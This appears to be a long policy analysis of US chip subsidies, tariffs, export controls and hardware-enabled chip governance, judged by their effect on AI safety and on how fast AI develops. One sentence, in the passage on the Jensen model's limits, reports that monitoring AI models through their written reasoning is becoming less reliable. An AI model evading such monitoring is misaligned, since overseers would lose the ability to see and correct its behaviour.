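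A plan to make vastly more chips seems to undo that advantage. Lovely wrote that many people in AI safety expect more compute to make AGI arrive sooner and to speed up takeoff, although he didn't name them. He predicted that Altman wouldn't raise $7 trillion.

The spending grew anyway. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Lovely later wrote that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals that year. Private demand on this scale makes it less likely that government grants determine how quickly AI develops.

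### The hardware overhang

Altman's 2023 argument about hardware overhang is also a serious reply to people who want to restrict AI chips. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power that lets AI capabilities jump suddenly once someone uses it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* considered what could happen if governments banned large training runs for 20 years while chipmakers carried on as usual. If the price of compute halved every two and a half years, it would fall 256-fold over the ban, and $7 trillion worth would cost about $27 billion. Whoever first broke the ban, or trained a model after it ended, could then skip many intermediate steps, leaving researchers no chance to study slightly weaker systems first.

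Another version of the argument applies even if no chip sits idle. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that finishes training can use the same chips to run many copies. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that delay makes this worse, because the final model keeps getting smaller relative to the resources used to train it. Better algorithms add to the problem, since they get more out of existing chips.

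These are good reasons to be wary of a long ban on training that leaves chip production alone. They also apply to the voluntary slowdowns that Pachocki hopes for. Companies that stopped training larger models would probably use their chips for something else but could switch them back to training later.

None of this is a reason to build more chips. A thought experiment from the LessWrong debate between Lovely's critics and defenders helps explain why. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI might arrive the next day, with almost no time for anyone to adjust, so speeding everything up can't always make takeoff slower. If everyone instead slept for 20 years and woke to find nothing changed, AGI would come 20 years later, but takeoff would be just as fast. The speed of takeoff depends on which inputs become more plentiful before AGI arrives. If a shortage of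 chips is the main thing holding back very powerful AI, then chips are the input that safety advocates should least want to make more plentiful.

Altman's defenders replied that idle chips are the real danger. They argued that if every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers can see the effects of each increase and correct mistakes. One commenter, who works on AI chips, added that designers tailor them to particular kinds of model, so a very different and more dangerous system might not run well on them. These points have some force, but chips used to answer customers' questions can be switched to training a new model. And if the concern is flexible chips that a future system could use, having fewer of them is still safer.

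People also define "overhang" differently. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, one reader was puzzled by Altman's claim because developers in 2023 could still have spent much more on compute. If overhang includes chips that companies could buy but haven't, it was already large, and the enormous spending since then has used some of it up. That is a point in Altman's favour, but it doesn't justify a subsidy that increases the number of chips available to buy.

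A government can lift a training ban in a day, and developers can then use every existing chip. If it lifts a limit on new fabs, companies still need years to build them, so the chip supply grows gradually. Better algorithms could still produce a jump in AI capabilities during those years, but there would be fewer chips to run them on. Someone who wants a cap on training and fears an overhang should therefore also want slower growth in chip production, which is an additional reason to oppose subsidies that speed it up.

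### A model of compute prices and safety

The argument that subsidies lead to danger leaves out how developers would respond to cheaper compute. They could spend the savings on more powerful AI, safety or both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models that choice mathematically.

Each developer in the model buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it into two parts. It uses Xₚ to improve performance and Xₛ to improve safety. The results are:

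p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds of safety, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. B and A measure how productive a developer is at performance and safety work, respectively. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance or twice the odds of safety.

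The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 0, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. When θ is high, each gain in performance cancels much of the safety work. θ could also be negative, for instance if customers would only buy self-driving cars that were both capable and safe.

The developers then compete. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer with p = 3 facing one with p = 1 wins 75% of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer pays a cost d. A developer's expected payoff is:

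u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

The symbol σ stands for the chance that nobody causes a disaster. In the main version, every developer can cause one independently, so two developers who are each 90% safe give σ = 81%. In the other version, only the winner can cause one, so σ depends only on the winner's safety. Spending on performance raises a developer's own chance of winning, while part of the benefit of its safety work goes to its rivals, so competition can lead every developer to spend too little on safety.

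Jensen and colleagues used a computer to look for Nash equilibria, in which no developer can do better by changing its plan alone. With identical developers who all pay the same price, they found that a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. They call this Claim 1. It also means that cheaper compute makes everyone less safe when θ is above α/β, and safer when θ is below it. (One sentence in their introduction has the condition backwards, but the formal claim and the algebra agree.)

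The algebra is short. If a developer multiplies both Xₛ and Xₚ by some number c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both inputs. Performance rises by about 41% in every case, but the effect on safety depends on θ:

| θ | Change in safety odds | Chance of avoiding disaster, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up about 19% | 91.5% |
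| 1 | none | 90% |
| 1.5 | down about 16% | 88.3% |

At θ = 1.5, the extra safety work alone would raise the odds by 41%, but the higher performance then cuts those raised odds by about 41%, leaving them 16% lower than at the start. The table shows only how safety scales when both inputs double. It doesn't show the equilibrium, because real developers facing a lower price would choose how much more to buy and might change the split between safety and performance.

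Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between performance and safety is probably the more likely case, but they don't estimate θ for real AI. They mention one piece of evidence against such a conflict, that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. Pachocki's account of OpenAI in 2026 is also mixed. He considers its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, much better aligned than the one before, but says that monitoring models through their written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

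The other claims are about giving cheaper compute to one developer only.

According to Claim 2, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Its rivals can then hardly compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely, unless θ is low. The claim assumes that developers care only about winning. If they want more powerful AI for its own sake, even an unbeatable leader may keep pursuing performance.

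Claim 3 covers the case where one developer is better than the other at producing performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer as long as θ is above −1. If both can, this holds only at high θ. At low θ it is better to subsidise the less productive developer, because a growing lead for the stronger one pushes the weaker one to cut corners. In the paper's example, which halves the price of compute for the subsidised developer, subsidising neither is best at the highest values of θ.

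Under Claim 4, if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far harder than the other does, it is better to subsidise the developer who thinks it is harder. This can fail when their views are closer together, and it doesn't hold in general when both can cause a disaster. If one developer is more careful only because it expects a disaster to do more damage, subsidising the less careful one is often better, because the less careful one will cut many corners if it falls behind, whereas the more careful one won't.

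These results all have limits. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for a selection of values rather than proving them mathematically. Compute is the model's only input, which leaves out researchers and data. Developers can't enter or leave the race, although cheaper compute might attract new ones. If three developers were each 90% safe and could each cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one would be 73%, down from 81% with two. The race also lasts a single round, so the model can't represent the loss of time for safety research, which is the harm that opponents of acceleration mention most.

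### Subsidies with and without export controls

A grant for a fab in Arizona goes to a manufacturer such as TSMC or Intel, and Nvidia's customers around the world can buy the chips. If the grant lowers the price of compute, it does so for competing developers at the same time. Without export controls, Claim 1 therefore fits best, although real developers aren't identical. The subsidy makes AI more dangerous if θ is above α/β and safer if it is below. Someone who expects safety to get much harder as AI becomes more powerful (a high θ) has a reason to oppose the subsidy.

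If export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the cheaper chips, the subsidy favours the United States and its allies over China, which is closer to the situation in the claims about helping one competitor. But a tax credit for part of the cost of a factory comes nowhere near making compute so cheap that China can't compete, so supporters of American leadership can't rely on Claim 2, which offers no assurance when the advantage is moderate. In that case, safety may get worse.

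Claims 3 and 4, which concern unequal competitors, don't settle the matter either. Under Claim 3, if the United States is better at turning compute into performance, helping it is often better than helping China, but sometimes the best choice is to help neither. Claim 4 applies only if American developers believe safety is much harder to achieve than Chinese developers do, and if only the winner of the race could cause a disaster. The second condition looks doubtful because companies in both countries already use powerful systems.

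A country also contains competing developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. A subsidy combined with export controls would give all of them cheaper compute while increasing their lead over China. Claim 1 is still relevant to someone who worries mainly about the race between these companies. The gap between the two countries matters more to someone who worries mainly about China, but export controls can widen that gap without making chips cheaper at home. An AI safety advocate could therefore reasonably support the controls and oppose the subsidies, although Jensen and colleagues didn't test what happens when a government raises the price for only one side.

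They did suggest that later research study a different kind of subsidy, one that would give developers cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

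## Support with conditions, and what policy institutes have asked for

A middle position on chip policy is to support subsidies only for companies that make safety commitments in return. Someone can hold it without deciding whether more fabs make AI safer or more dangerous. Governments will probably keep subsidising chips either way, so they might as well get some safeguards in exchange.

Attaching conditions to a grant works only if the company wants the money enough to accept them and is able to carry them out. The CHIPS Act gives its biggest manufacturing grants to companies that make chips, such as TSMC and Intel. But Nvidia decides which security features its AI chips have, and it has no fab to claim a grant for. A condition on TSMC's grant would affect Nvidia's designs only if TSMC agreed to turn away customers whose chips lacked the required features, and TSMC might turn down the grant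 instead.

### What the government could ask for

The CHIPS Act already bars a company that takes a manufacturing grant from materially expanding its chip production in China for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. The tax credit comes with a similar rule. This stops a company from building at home with public money while using its own money to expand in China. A safety advocate who wants democracies to stay ahead will like this condition, but it does nothing about races between American companies.

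Security standards are another option. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, lists cybersecurity and operational security among the factors the Commerce Department considers when it funds suppliers of materials and equipment. Some award agreements encourage companies to join FBI programmes that share threat intelligence. Applicants for research money can consult a technology protection guidebook from NIST, the standards agency that runs the CHIPS programmes. These measures protect fabs and chip designs, but not trained AI models, which sit in other companies' data centres. Vague standards also wouldn't help much. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* notes that the European Chips Act calls for "trusted" chips, although nobody has clearly defined the term.

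The government could also require companies to report their AI chip sales, as Khan proposed in 2021. TSMC could report how many AI processors it made for each designer, but it usually wouldn't know which data centre received them. Nvidia and the server makers are better placed to report that. GAO describes no such requirement in the awards.

Under the research programme's current rules, companies may have to hand over shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later), royalties or licences to their inventions. Shares might give the government some influence over a company, though its passive stake in Intel doesn't. A licence is probably the most useful of these for safety, because if a company used public money to invent a good way of detecting tampering, the government could let every chipmaker use it.

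Government ownership of shares can even work against safety, because the government loses money when it restricts the company's sales. Washington has a similar financial interest in some exports to China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that when the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips there, the president announced that the United States would receive 25%.

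None of the conditions GAO describes concerns AI safety. The department chooses projects mainly for their effect on the economy and national security, and also considers their finances, technical readiness and plans for workers.

The department can also drop conditions after a company has signed, and it has done so for companies other than Intel. Between January 2025 and April 2026 it renegotiated awards with 14 companies. Some no longer have to provide childcare for employees, and two projects no longer have to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The department now treats all six of Intel's subsidised projects as complete because Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, whether or not the factories are finished. A safety condition would therefore be more secure in the law itself, like the limits on China, than in an award agreement. The bill to extend the tax credit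 is an obvious place to add one.

### Secure, Governable Chips

The remaining option is to pay for hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into a chip that let an authority verify or limit its location or use. The idea of spending chip research money on them goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). However, the report recommended funding most of the work another way.

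One proposal is to put a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip made for data centres. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) and, where the rules required it, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

An operating licence is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, like a software subscription. The regulator could refuse to renew it if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or wouldn't cooperate with a legally required check.

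The chip could also help a developer prove what it had done, such as how much computing or which dataset a training run used, without handing over the data. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip whose reports the user can't forge. The US government could have used something like this to check the reports on large training runs that President Biden's executive order required.

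Some of the technology is already in everyday use. iPhones use it to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But companies don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS therefore suggested working in stages:

1. Companies put an early version of the operating licence on exported chips through a firmware update.
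2. They make chips tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see whether someone has interfered with them.
3. They work towards tamper-proof chips, which would need fewer inspections.

The report estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Even then, older chips would stay in use for years.

CNAS's main incentive for companies costs no public money. The Commerce Department would promise better access to export markets to companies that built in the required features, for example by relaxing its licensing rules for lower-risk customers in China. The idea is based on advance market commitments, in which a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it. Safety advocates who want fewer chips in the world may dislike this incentive because it rewards companies for making chips controllable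 by letting them sell more, and if the controls turned out to be weak, the extra chips would already be in China.

Public research money plays a smaller part in the plan. NIST, the Semiconductor Research Corporation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would help fund work outside the big chip companies, such as tamper-proof enclosures. None of the report's six recommendations mentions the CHIPS Act, but NIST was already responsible for the law's $11 billion research programme.

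### What governments have funded since

Very little of the $11 billion seems to have gone to governable chips. Commerce awarded the Semiconductor Research Corporation $285 million in January 2025, but the money was for digital twins, which are computer models of factory processes, and Commerce ended the award in December. GAO found that the department had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion in all and had spent only about $507 million of the research money.

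The law allows for this kind of work. It directs the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the main research body it created, to emphasise four technical areas, including measurement for security and supply chain verification. But in August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled the award to the nonprofit that ran the centre, and the nonprofit closed the next month. The department's new call for proposals stresses AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. It still allows projects in the four areas, so a company with a plan for tamper-evident AI chips could apply.

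OBSIDIA's proposed award is the closest thing so far, but a regulator couldn't use software that spots counterfeit parts to find out how an owner was using an AI chip.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has paid for research much closer to the original idea, commissioning a series of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding such mechanisms to AI chips to help with international governance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" on the device that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Two countries that didn't trust each other could then check that both were keeping to an agreement. Two of the interim report's four authors worked at ARIA, so the agency helped develop the idea it was funding.

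*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the further possibility of limiting how many AI chips someone can connect to each other. That could stop a buyer from combining many small orders into one large training cluster.

### Chip location bills

Congress has shown more interest in knowing where chips are. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026.

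News reports disagree about what the bill requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a press release from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary can waive some rules if they would hurt American competitiveness.

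The bill's wording supports ZDNet Korea's account. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the committee passed. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that audits need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, so that smugglers can't move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

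The toughest option is for the chip to answer a signal, or ping, from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. With several servers in different places, the authorities can narrow down the location. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

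In November 2026, negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, along with two others that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter export controls in the final text, which Rehman expected in December. The outcome is uncertain. A year earlier, Nvidia opposed a provision that would have made chip companies serve American buyers first, and Congress dropped it from the defence act.

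The Senate also passed a narrower bill in May 2026. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers who exposed illegal chip exports would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. The bill still needed House approval.

None of these bills depends on subsidies, which weakens the case for using them to obtain safeguards. If Congress can require location checks on every exported AI chip, it doesn't need to pay TSMC or Intel to accept them. A subsidy condition could still help if industry blocks the mandate. It could also cover chips that stay in the United States. The Chip Security Act doesn't cover those chips, so it does little to address concerns about what American developers do with them.

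### Backdoors, costs and lost customers

A mechanism that lets an authority switch off a chip could also let a hacker or a hostile government do so. Customers may also worry that it will spy on them. CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, because users can prove specific facts without revealing sensitive data. This is a good answer on privacy but a less convincing one on control, since whoever issues the operating licences can disable a customer's chips, and a foreign customer has to trust that Washington won't do so in a trade dispute. Location checks alone don't require the power to disable chips.

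Customers would also have to trust the factory. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and production, and recommended combining several. A fab on American soil might reassure an American buyer, but it would do little for a buyer who fears the American government.

Chip companies also object to the cost and difficulty. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could meet them, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account,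 and Foster has a reason to want it believed, but it fits with CNAS's finding that many of the needed features already exist. Still, Nvidia's reported assurance covers only the bill's measures, and reporting a chip's location is much easier than resisting an attacker with a laboratory.

The most serious commercial objection is that foreign buyers will go elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American export rules. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

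The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figure is weak support for it. Those chips were sold in China, where American export controls already limit the competition and Beijing wants its own suppliers. We can learn little from those sales about whether a buyer in Brazil or India would give up Nvidia's chips over a location check.

Location checks might even help sales. If chip owners can prove that their chips are still in place, regulators have less reason to restrict a whole country, and CNAS hoped that better enforcement would allow narrower export controls. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, told congressional leaders that verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The companies admitted that they would benefit, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik's Chinese service (June 2026). Sellers would also be less likely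 to lose buyers if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands adopted the same standards, because customers would then have few other places to buy.

### What the institutes have said

Policy institutes have written much more about controlling chips than about who should pay for fabs. The clearest support for fab subsidies from a safety-minded institute is still Khan's 2021 paper, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a large share of AI safety work. That is a reason to expect CSET to be interested in AI risk, but it doesn't explain support for fab subsidies, since people who share the foundation's concerns disagree about them.

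The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific and industrial progress, has supported the research side of the CHIPS Act. About a year and a half after the law passed, IFP argued for an ambitious National Semiconductor Technology Center that would invest where private companies don't, and hoped its success would persuade Congress to keep funding it. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* later criticised the centre as too cautious and too dependent on consensus. Both arguments are about American technology, and someone who fears cheaper compute could oppose the research for the same reasons they give for supporting it.

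IAPS has publicly supported governable chips through its work with CNAS, but supporting a security module isn't the same as supporting a factory subsidy, and IAPS took no position on fabs in the recommendations it published with CNAS. The institutes' writings on this subject also come from a small group of people. Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and the British research, and Withers worked on both the CNAS report and the 2026 paper on manufacturing. The institutes' agreement therefore counts for less than it would if different people had reached it independently.

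It is unclear whether RAND, the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation or Anthropic has a position on fab subsidies. In its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic called for tighter chip export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, neither of which is a subsidy for chip factories.

### OpenAI and the tax credit

OpenAI has asked for public money more directly than any of the institutes. Its March 2025 submission to the AI Action Plan, by Chris Lehane, backed tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for AI infrastructure. OpenAI also asked the government to encourage partnerships that would bring hardware-enabled mechanisms to market, mainly to protect chips in countries with a poor record of preventing smuggling. The submission doesn't mention the CHIPS Act or make the mechanisms a condition of the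 money.

Seven months later, in a letter of October 2025, OpenAI's Lehane asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the chip tax credit to AI data centres, AI servers, parts for the electricity grid and more of the chip supply chain. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. His request for the wider credit included no safety commitments. Altman repeated that request in November, saying that rebuilding American industry "across the entire stack" would help everyone in the business (Business Day, 2025).

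A credit for data centres would go straight to whoever builds them, whereas a credit for fabs reaches AI developers only if TSMC and Nvidia pass on some of the savings. OpenAI's letter mentions a $500 billion commitment to its Stargate data centres. If all of that qualified at 35%, the credit would be worth $175 billion, more than four times the CHIPS Act's manufacturing fund. Some of the spending surely wouldn't qualify, but other companies would also claim the credit.

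Opponents of faster AI therefore have more reason to fight this request than a grant for a fab in Arizona. It is also the best opportunity for people who want to attach conditions, because the recipients would include the companies that train the most powerful AI systems. In return for the credit, Congress could require safety testing, protection of trained models or reports on large training runs, and those companies would be able to comply.

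Most of the public criticism was about money. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee on 18 November 2025 described the request as repurposing a credit that Congress had created to bring chip supply chains back to the United States. *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, called on Congress to attach enforceable public-benefit requirements to any support. The piece focused on electricity bills, strained local grids and corporate handouts, but a safety requirement could take the same legal form.

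### Who supports what

| Who | Position on chip subsidies | Conditions or related requests | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, CSET | Supports grants and tax credits for leading-edge fabs | Separately, reporting of AI chip sales to countries of concern | 2021 |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Support subsidies for domestic fabs | Separately, licensing and tracking of AI chips | 2025 |
| IFP | Supports public funding for chip research | A more ambitious national research centre | About early 2024 |
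| OpenAI | Supports subsidies and wants a wider tax credit | Backs hardware-enabled mechanisms, but not as a condition | March and October 2025 |
| Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager | Suggest studying conditional subsidies for compute | A commitment to a certain level of safety | 2023 |
| CNAS and IAPS | No position on fabs in their joint recommendations | Security features in return for export access, plus some public research money | January 2024 |
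| Garrison Lovely, journalist | Opposed Altman's plan for a huge increase in chip supply; not a position on the CHIPS Act | None | 2024 |
| Michel, Cato Institute (not a safety advocate) | Opposes extending the tax credit | None | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Not established | Tighter chip export controls | March 2025 |
| RAND, Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not established | Not established | – |

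## Where safety-minded researchers stand on chip tariffs

Tariffs, like subsidies, give companies a reason to build fabs in America, but they make compute more expensive, at least until those fabs open. An AI safety advocate who wants chips made in America and fears cheap compute therefore has some reason to prefer tariffs to subsidies. Hardly anyone in AI safety has made that argument publicly, probably in part because the chip tariff now in force has almost no effect on American AI companies.

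### The duty in force

On 14 January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% Section 232 tariff on a small group of advanced chips, starting the next day. His proclamation, printed in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), followed a Commerce Department investigation, which found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. The department recommended a narrow tariff at once and much broader tariffs after trade talks, with reductions for companies that invest in American chip production.

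*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, sets out the two measurements that determine which chips the narrow duty covers. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can read its memory. A chip is taxable if its performance score is between 14,000 and 17,500 and its bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or if it falls within a second, even narrower pair of ranges that are a little higher. Together, the two pairs seem to cover only Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips are above both.

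Even for those two products, importers don't pay the tariff if the chips are for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips that are imported and then re-exported.

According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Chips to Minerals* (2026), the Commerce Department eased its licensing rules for selling H200s to China the day before the proclamation. To get a licence, the seller has to show that the United States has enough of the chips, that making them for China won't use up factory capacity American customers need, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips. So an H200 made in Taiwan travels to America for testing, the importer pays the 25% tariff, and the chip goes on to China. White & Case connect this arrangement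 to Trump's earlier demand that the government receive 25% of such sales.

In practice, the tariff is a fee on selling AI chips to China. A safety advocate who wants China to have less compute should compare the taxed sales with the stricter licensing that came before, and by that standard the January policy loosened controls. The administration has sounded stricter since. In late November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said it would tighten controls if the most advanced chips had reached China, and Trump said China shouldn't have Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*.

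American data centres have kept importing almost tax-free. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid. A 25% tax on all of them would have come to about $36 billion. Much of the value reflects higher prices per machine. The number of processing units imported from Mexico, a major supplier of servers, fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose about three and a half times, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that opposes the tariffs.

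### The broader tariff under discussion

The data-centre exemption may not last. The proclamation required the commerce secretary to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department still hadn't published it at the end of August.

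That same week Politico reported that the White House was considering a tariff on chips and many products that contain them, including laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers. Officials were also considering phasing in the tariff, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Working On Semiconductor Tariff Framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says*. Lutnick confirmed on 2 September that a tariff was coming and summed up the policy as "if you build here, you don't pay", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He gave no rate, product list or starting date. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports that, according to the Taiwanese government, the administration still hadn't published a rate for the broader tariff on 26 November.

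Taiwan negotiated a quota earlier in the year, so it already knows roughly what tariffs its chipmakers will face. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plant's capacity duty-free during construction and 1.5 times afterward. Chips beyond the quota would face the general tariff rate, capped at 15%.

Suppose TSMC is building fabs in Arizona that can make 100,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free. When the fabs open, its quota falls to 150,000, but the fabs now make 100,000, so TSMC can still supply 250,000 duty-free. The formula moves production to America without reducing the supply of chips, at least from companies that agree to build. It also rewards a company for always having another plant under construction, or for finishing slowly.

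Korean officials expect Washington to apply the same formula to Samsung and SK Hynix. This would be harder for the two companies, because memory makers keep costs down by concentrating production in very large clusters. Lutnick has claimed that Taiwan agreed to move as much as 40% of its chip capacity to the United States. TSMC expects about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once all its plants there are complete, which is still years away.

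The tariffs that Greer proposed in November over excess manufacturing capacity would mostly spare the AI industry. He proposed them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. Mint reports that chips, servers, storage, personal computers, smartphones and most chipmaking equipment are exempt, although technology imports from China would face an additional tariff of up to 10%. Some parts for chip-testing machines aren't exempt. The exemption for chips is odd, since Greer named South Korean chips as a leading example of the excess capacity the tariffs are meant to address. Public comments close on 5 January 2027, hearings start on 25 January, and the final decision is due by 11 March.

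### How much a tariff would slow AI

A broad 25% tariff without exemptions would add $7,500 to the price of each Nvidia H100 chip, assuming a price of $30,000, or $750 million for a data centre with 100,000 of them. Today's duty wouldn't apply to these chips, both because American data centres are exempt and because the H100's memory bandwidth is below the taxable range.

A company facing a 25% tariff on $3 billion of chips can pay $3.75 billion for them or spend the same $3 billion on fewer chips. The second case gives a rough estimate of how much a tariff might delay AI. If compute would otherwise keep doubling about every six months, the pace that Sastry and colleagues reported, and every company kept its spending unchanged, each level of compute would arrive about 1.9 months later. The delay is six months multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old, or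 6 × log₂(1.25).

| Duty | Extra cost of 100,000 chips | Chips that $3 billion buys | Delay in compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $450 million | 87,000 | 1.2 months |
| 25% | $750 million | 80,000 | 1.9 months |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | 67,000 | 3.5 months |
| 100% | $3 billion | 50,000 | 6 months |

A tariff causes each of these delays only once. If the duty stays at 25% for ten years, AI companies are still only about two months behind the trend. The real delay could be shorter, because companies may spend more and Nvidia could absorb part of the duty. It could be longer if higher prices made investors cut their spending.

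Chips and servers are also only part of what a data centre costs, so CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on both would raise the cost of building data centres by 15.6%. Under the table's assumptions, that amounts to a delay of a little over a month. CCIA describes the effect far more dramatically, as putting about $900 billion of planned American data-centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031.

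*The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief by the Washington think tank CSIS with funding from CCIA, compares several kinds of tariff. It estimates that about 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centres goes to semiconductors. In its worst case, a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them adds $1.4 trillion to the cost of a $2.7 trillion buildout. That figure appears to treat every data-centre chip as an import, though CSIS elsewhere assumes that only 60% are. At 60%, the tariff would add about $860 billion.

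A tariff's burden also depends on which products it covers. Most chips enter the United States inside other goods. According to CSIS's figures, exempting chips but taxing the servers that contain them would therefore reduce the burden by only about 20%. A tariff only on chips imported separately would burden AI companies much less.

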